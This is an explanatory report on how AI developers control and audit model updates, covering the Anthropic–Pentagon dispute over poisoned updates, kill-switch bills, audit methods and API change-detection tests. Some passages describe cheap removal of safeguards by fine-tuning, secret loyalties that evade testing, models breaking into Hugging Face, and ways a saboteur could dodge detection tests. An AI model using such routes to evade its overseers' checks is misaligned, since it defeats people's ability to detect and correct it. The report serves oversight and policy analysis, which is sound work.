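A customer that waits a week before installing any update gives others time to find its faults. Suppose a developer issues four security patches a year and one bad update, which it withdraws after five days (these numbers are invented). Waiting a week spares the customer five days of running the bad version, but leaves it for 4 × 7 = 28 days a year with security weaknesses that the developer has already fixed.

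If the developer labels its security patches and ships them separately, the customer can install those four immediately and delay the other 20 updates. But the customer then has to trust the label, and a dishonest insider would have a good reason to label a harmful change as a security patch. Waiting also works only because other customers install the updates sooner and run into faults first. If all customers waited a week, they would encounter the same fault a week later.

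Downloaded weights don't change until the holder acts, so every update is refused by default. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly adapt models instead of just running them. A repair to the original doesn't reach an adapted version unless its maker starts again from the new weights or repeats the repair, and many makers will have lost interest. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

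Careful users who have a copy of an old model can put a separate filter in front of it and keep the filter up to date. Someone who wants to misuse the model won't do that, and can also remove the safeguards from a new version. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that removing them takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. So publishing a version with better safeguards mainly helps people who weren't trying to do harm.

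Gomes doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, partly because hosted models have a similar weakness if customers can fine-tune them. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on OpenAI's servers with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undermined its safeguards. Restrictions may also push people towards channels that nobody oversees. The paper proposes building controls into chips, which could record what the chips run or limit unapproved work. This would give chipmakers and governments, rather than developers, some control over old copies, but it wouldn't affect chips people already own.

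### Whether Anthropic could interfere with the Pentagon's Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies. Anthropic called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. It refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

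Hegseth applied the label in March under two separate laws. The government's account of the danger then changed in a way that matters for anyone who runs a supplier's model:

- A memo of March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. It also warned of hidden backdoors, and of the model degrading as Anthropic introduced new data.
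- In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.
- On March 24, after Anthropic's denial, a second declaration by Michael left out that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions.
- In its later court filings, the government wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Its fear was that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update.

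Anthropic replied that an installed model is static, so it can't degrade or change by itself, and that the company can't access it, alter it or see what users type. In its appeal, Anthropic added that the Pentagon can test models before using them, according to Axios.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found nothing in the government's record to explain how a backdoor would work or why the department's own tests would miss hidden biases. She wrote that many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update undetected, so this risk wasn't specific to Anthropic. The law in that case covers sabotage by "an adversary", and she held that arguing openly over a contract doesn't make a company one. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

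A federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law and ruled for the government, two to one, on September 25. This statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that it would work when needed. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover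 "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The evidence that Anthropic couldn't interfere remotely is about as clear as litigation produces, and the government stopped arguing that it could. The fear of a poisoned update is more serious. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that a customer who only questions a finished model could easily miss a planted loyalty, so the Pentagon's tests are weaker protection than Anthropic implied. But this risk applies to any developer's model, and the Pentagon was signing up OpenAI at the time. If it fears poisoned updates, it needs a way to check how its suppliers train their models, which removing one supplier doesn't provide.

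Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, while other federal agencies may use Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20 Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely"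 still a risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for war activities, as Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

### Orders to change a product

Hegseth chose the label over the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude. Part of such an order might have been easy to obey, because the two disputed limits were in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But to remove refusals it had trained into the model, Anthropic would have had to produce new weights.

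The closest precedents involve Apple. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed increasing delays between guesses. The FBI wanted a version of the phone's software without these protections. It needed Apple's help because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed.

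Each guess takes the phone about 80 milliseconds. Without the delays, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 10,000 × 0.08 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Trying all one million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours.

The order let Apple restrict the software to that one phone. Apple refused anyway, arguing that other investigators and other governments would soon ask for the same thing. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because somebody else had helped it get into the phone. During the dispute, a judge in New York refused to issue a similar order in a drug case. No higher court ruled on the question, so the dispute set no binding precedent.

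In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide access to data that users had stored with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts data with keys Apple doesn't hold. The law forbade Apple to reveal the order, but The Washington Post reported it in February. Apple stopped offering the feature in the UK instead of building a way in, and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the order. The Financial Times then reported a second order, limited to British users. At the end of 2025 the feature was still unavailable in the UK.

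British law can also slow an update that makes a product more secure. Since a 2024 amendment, the government can require a company to warn it before making changes that would reduce the government's access to data.

### Aiming a change at one user

An order like the FBI's would be much easier to carry out on an AI service. The developer could add a rule that sends one account to a different model, or puts an extra instruction before that person's conversations. This takes minutes, so the developer could hardly argue that the order would tie up its engineers for weeks. The user's device would contain no special software for an expert to find later, and everyone else's answers would stay the same. The user might notice that the chatbot had started asking more questions about their friends, but would have nothing to compare it with.

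Two-person approval wouldn't prevent a government from secretly having a routing rule added for one account. Two engineers could approve the rule and the log could record it accurately, but a secrecy order could keep both engineers from telling anyone. Apple's British case became public through the press, and Apple could respond by withdrawing a feature that people knew about, whereas a company ordered to add a routing rule for one account would have no such feature to withdraw.

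A design like Apple's Private Cloud Compute would make it harder to secretly give one person a special version, because that version would either receive no requests or appear in the public log. But if the log doesn't include the system prompt, it wouldn't reveal an instruction added there. A government could also order the developer to abandon the design, although users would probably find out.

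Courts have already changed AI services for large groups of users. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that lasted until late September. OpenAI told its users, who could not have noticed the change from their chats alone.

### Laws that require an off switch

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to always be able to switch off, slow down or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass it this year and has pointed to unauthorised hacking by advanced models whose weights are not public. California's legislature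 passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill.

If a law required a company to have an off switch, the company's executives would decide when to use it, unless the law also let an official or a court order them to. The European Union has gone further in giving officials power over developers. In August 2026 it gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model, but the developer's engineers still have to carry this out.

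A switch that suspends a model for everyone can also be stolen or misused. Whoever controls it can cut off hospitals and power companies that depend on the model, so suspending a whole service should require at least as many people as releasing a new model. Pausing one faulty feature is less dangerous, so the person on duty can still do it alone.

The bill's aim is in tension with the government's position in the Pentagon case. The government told a court that a developer able to shut off Claude in the middle of an operation would be a grave risk, and Anthropic's best answer was that it had no such ability. If a shutdown law covered copies inside military systems, developers would have to build that ability. Congress could avoid this by giving the switch for each copy to whoever runs it, which for military copies would be the Pentagon or its cloud company. That doesn't work for downloaded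 weights, because a person who runs a stolen or dangerous model at home won't shut it down.

### Approving planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more settled way of handling updates. Makers of medical devices normally need its permission again before making a significant change. That rule suits a hip implant better than a program that improves with new data. Since December 2022, the law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In its guidance for AI devices, the agency asks for a description of each planned change, the method for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

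The plan for a hypothetical program that detects strokes in brain scans might allow its maker to release versions retrained on scans from new hospitals. Each version would have to find at least 92% of strokes and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy scans, in a test set that the training team has never seen. The maker would have to apply again to add tumour detection, however good the results were.

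Makers of medical devices that connect to the internet must be able to issue security patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical weaknesses. The FDA doesn't usually review a change in advance if its only purpose is to strengthen security.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for a chatbot. The plan might let staff tighten a safety filter within a stated range, or retrain on new data if no safety test result worsens by more than a set margin. It might require outside consent for any other change. Under such a plan, OpenAI would have needed consent to train GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, because doing so changed what the training rewarded.

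Such a plan would be harder to write for a chatbot than for the stroke program, because a chatbot has millions of uses and people disagree about what a good answer is in many of them. The stroke program does one thing, and doctors can check whether it was right. The FDA can also keep a device off the market if its maker ignores the plan, whereas a developer that writes and approves its own plan can change it whenever following it becomes inconvenient.

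## Checking a developer's control of updates from outside

When a developer says that two people approve every change, its customers and regulators mostly have to trust it. An outside auditor can test the claim by examining the company's records and trying to get around its rules. People without special access can learn much less, but they can read published prompts and run cheap statistical tests on the live service.

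### What an auditor should ask for

- **The access list.** It should cover every person and automated account that can push a change. The auditor should export it directly from the systems, so that nobody can tidy it first, and compare it with the payroll and with the accounts that actually pushed changes. If 50 accounts have push access and only 17 used it last quarter, the company should be able to say why the other 33 need it.
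- **A sample of live changes.** The auditor picks changes from the servers' own records and traces each one back to its proposal. Starting from the approvals instead would never turn up a change that nobody approved.
- **Approvals by a change's own author.** A program can easily find records with the same name in both places. It will miss an engineer who has two accounts, or who told an AI agent what to write and then approved the result, unless the records also show who owns each account and who instructed each agent.
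- **Every use of emergency access, with the review that followed.** A year without any can mean that the company is well run, or that engineers in a hurry borrow a colleague's password.
- **Every failed signature check.** A perfect record is ambiguous here too, because a check that someone has switched off never fails. The auditor can settle the matter by watching a spare server try to load a deliberately altered file.
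- **Permission for a break-in test.** An authorised team tries to push an unapproved change.

### A fictional audit

Tarnside, a hypothetical developer, changed its live system 3,012 times last quarter. The auditor's program matches 3,000 of those changes to an approval. The auditor then reads the 12 unmatched changes, a random 60 of the 3,000, and all the records of emergencies and failed signature checks.

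| What the auditor examined | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| 12 live changes with no approval | 11 were servers returning to an approved version after a crash; one was an edit to the system prompt that stayed live for 40 minutes |
| 60 approved changes | 57 were in order; in 3, an engineer had told an AI agent what to write and then approved it |
| 14 uses of emergency access | 12 had a proper review; in 2, the person who declared the emergency also reviewed it |
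| 23 failed signature checks | 21 came from a compressed model that someone forgot to sign; 2 had no explanation |
| 6 attempts at an unapproved change | The software blocked 5 |

Three faults in 60 is 5%, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14% (the 95% confidence interval), or roughly 30 to 420 of the 3,000 changes. The auditor can conclude that some engineers at Tarnside approve their own agents' work and that the software doesn't stop them. If the records name whoever instructed each agent, the company can get the exact number by searching all 3,000.

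The edit to the system prompt is the most worrying result. The servers' records show the line's wording, when it was live and which administrator's account it came from. But someone who had stolen the administrator's password would have left the same records, so the audit can't establish who made the edit.

If all 60 sampled changes had been in order, how reassuring would that be? When b of N changes are bad, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is about

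P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵇ

If an auditor reads a random sample of 60 out of 3,000 changes, the chance that it includes at least one bad change is 95% if 150 are bad, 45% if 30 are bad, and 2% if only one is. A sample with no bad changes is therefore good evidence against widespread sloppiness but almost no evidence against a saboteur, who may need only one change. To have a 95% chance of reading one particular change, the auditor would have to read 2,850 of the 3,000. It makes more sense to read every change to the system prompt, the filter thresholds and the approval tool, perhaps 200 a quarter, and to sample the rest lightly.

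Records can look normal despite some kinds of wrongdoing. Two engineers who conspire will propose and approve their change in the usual way, and a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature. The company may also hide some systems from the auditor. If Tarnside pays for 10,000 servers and its logs cover 9,400, the auditor should ask about the other 600.

### Trying to push an unapproved change

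The test team needs written permission, a harmless change, such as an extra blank line in the system prompt, and a practised way to reverse it. As few people as possible should know the date, since staff who expect a test will watch their alerts more closely.

Tarnside's team tried to push a change without approval, to approve its own change from a second account, to load unsigned weights, to load an old signed version, and to use the emergency route without declaring an emergency. The software blocked every attempt. Then an administrator on the team switched off the approval rule, pushed the blank line and switched the rule back on within two minutes. The system sent an alert, but nobody read it for nine hours.

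The successful attempt proves that at least one person can change the product alone, whatever the written policy is. The failed attempts show only that this team couldn't get through by those routes on that day. A harmful line in the system prompt could have reached every user in those nine hours.

### Logs that insiders can't edit

Nearly everything in the audit depends on the logs being accurate. Someone who can push a change to a server can often edit the log on that server too, and an insider who has slipped in a secret instruction has a reason to do so. The server should therefore send each log entry immediately to storage run by people who can't push changes and don't report to anyone who can. Some storage services help by blocking deletion. Amazon's has a compliance mode in which even the account's owner can't delete a protected file before a set date without closing the account.

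A company can also chain the entries together, so that the hash of each entry depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash changes and so do the 500 that follow. An insider who controls the whole log can recompute all 501 in less than a second, and the forged chain will look valid. As with a public release log, only someone who saved one of the original hashes can expose the forgery, so the company should regularly send its latest hash to an outsider. If it does so every hour, an insider has at most an hour after an entry is made to rewrite it undetected.

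Chaining can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. When Anthropic's biology filters were off for its vendors' traffic, for example, so was the logging of what they would have flagged. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing records that different organisations keep. If the cloud company's records show that a server restarted at 2:10 a.m. and the developer's log has no reason for it, somebody should explain the restart. An edit to a system prompt in memory needs no restart, so this comparison would miss it.

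### What outsiders have examined

The evaluation group METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, it assessed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence didn't establish it. One smaller problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no.

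In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the danger that a model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this "relatively lightweight" review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

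Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That doubt matters for updates because a company that can't reliably notice what its agents are doing may also fail to notice an employee using one to make a secret change.

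METR's review was about models that go wrong by themselves, not people who alter them. The section of Anthropic's August report that METR reviewed is about 70 pages long, and less than one page covers the claim that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

METR's access has since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest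 of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

Redactions made on narrow grounds can still remove much of an outside reviewer's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, including one unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

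None of these reviews traces changes from proposal to live model, and no leading developer appears to have published an audit that does. METR's new access might be enough for such an audit if it includes the deployment logs.

The closest thing to an outside check on a developer's control of updates is probably a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, including how the company authorises, tests and approves changes. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these reports to business customers in confidence. But the company decides which systems the accountants examine, and the standard criteria suit ordinary software better than model weights. A customer with a report should check whether it covers the weights, the system prompts and the safety filters, or only the website and its databases.

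### What current rules require

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the White House accord of September 2026 touch on the control of models, but none is mainly about ordinary updates.

| Rule | Scope in its own words | Unauthorised alteration | Theft | Routine updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, security practices | "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | Yes, of weights | Yes | No separate duty; a new public report only for a "substantially modified version" |
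| SB 53, incident reports | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration of weights that results in "death or bodily injury" | Only if someone is hurt | Only if someone is hurt | No |
| EU code, security commitment | "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" | Not named, but partly covered through access and insider threats | Yes | Only if a change seriously weakens the case that the model's risks are acceptable |
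| White House accord | Models that "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Not named | Not named | Not named, though monitoring continues during deployment |

SB 53 comes closest to addressing the problem. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their security practices, including how they protect "unreleased" model weights from modification by internal parties. "Unreleased" could mean weights that the public can't download, which would include those behind ChatGPT, or weights of models that haven't launched yet, which would leave out every live system. On either reading, the clause covers only weights, so it would not have applied to the people who edited Grok's system prompt without permission in 2025.

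The act also leaves the developer to explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act doesn't require an outside audit. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including certain false statements about how the developer manages those risks.

The EU code's security commitment lasts until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted, so it clearly covers live models. Companies that sign have to state which attackers they defend against, including insiders, and the code asks for background checks on people who can read or change unreleased weights. The code is less clear about an engineer with legitimate access who makes a change that nobody approved. That is arguably misuse of authorised access, which the main commitment doesn't mention.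 Further training or new tools can require a company to revise its report to regulators, but rewording a system prompt normally wouldn't.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful models whether or not a company signs. The Act also lets the European Commission demand documents, which could presumably include records of changes.

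The White House accord is voluntary too, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check that the controls work. On December 3, the White House announced dates for this, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

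- By December 31, 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, they committed to having minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

These controls cover what models do, so an audit could satisfy the accord without checking who can edit a system prompt. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore agree a different scope with an auditor of its choice. A company could include the control of updates in that scope, and anyone judging the result should check the auditor's terms to see whether it did.

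### What published prompts can show

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. Anyone can save dated copies and compare them. xAI keeps its prompts in a public code repository where each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so it is hard to rewrite an old entry secretly. Release notes are weaker evidence, because readers can't tell from the notes alone whether a change was left out.

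People can check whether the published prompt is the one in use by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions. It may refuse or make something up. But if ten people in separate new conversations get the same 300 words, the chatbot is very unlikely to have invented them.

Outsiders can also give the published prompt to the same model through the API and compare its answers with the app's. Suppose the app calls a certain politician honest in 70 of 100 conversations and the API version in 40 of 100. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7, so a gap of 30 shows that the two setups differ in some way. The cause could be a hidden instruction, but it could also be the app's search tool, its memory of earlier chats or a safety filter.

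### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Researchers have recently made it very cheap to detect an unannounced change to a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text a service returns.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score. At the lowest "temperature" setting it picks the top score, so a short prompt normally gets the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and tiny rounding differences on the servers decide between them. Even a very small change to the weights tends to break such a tie, after which one token wins every time. The test uses this in three steps:

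1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, and keep five that gave more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times to learn its normal mix of answers.
3. At each later check, send each of them three times and compare the answers with the normal mix.

In a simplified version where each tie is perfectly even, three answers to one prompt agree by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. If the alarm goes off only when this happens for all five prompts, the chance of a false alarm is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Hourly checks would then produce about nine false alarms a year. If two checks in a row must raise the alarm before anyone investigates, false alarms fall to about one every 120 years.

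The actual test scores how far the answers have shifted, and whoever runs it decides how large a shift counts as a change. On small open models that the researchers had altered, it scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly monitoring at that accuracy would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The cheapest comparable method that also used only the text a model returns would cost $67 a year and was slightly less accurate.

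Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 live services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days. This rule screens out false alarms, but it would have missed the Grok update of July 2025, which ran for 16 hours. The test also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, as the providers of many of the strongest commercial models do.

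An older test from the same group is cheaper still, at $0.14 a year, but it works only if the service returns log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for the likeliest tokens. Only 23% of the services the group could reach did so. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 services monitored for more than four months. None were at OpenAI's 19 services, including "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", whose name implies a fixed version. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details.

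A company could also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for such swaps that looks for individual answers the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it is designed to tolerate differences in the default system prompt, so that honest services don't set it off, and this makes it a poor way to catch secret edits to that prompt.

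All these tests have blind spots that a saboteur could use. They work through the API, so they would miss a line added only to the prompt in the ChatGPT or Claude app. They compare a service with its own past or with a known model, so they can't find a secret loyalty that was there from the start. They would also miss a routing rule that applied only to one person's account, because it wouldn't affect the tester's. Someone who controlled the routing could also recognise the test prompts and send them to an unchanged copy.

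A test also can't identify who made a change. An approved security patch, a saboteur's edit and a new type of graphics chip can all break the same tie, and the tester sees only that the answers are different. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't even distinguish a new model from a change in the machines that run it. But a test can show when the change happened. If it shows that a model changed on March 3, an auditor can ask for that day's log entry and the names of the people who proposed and approved the change.
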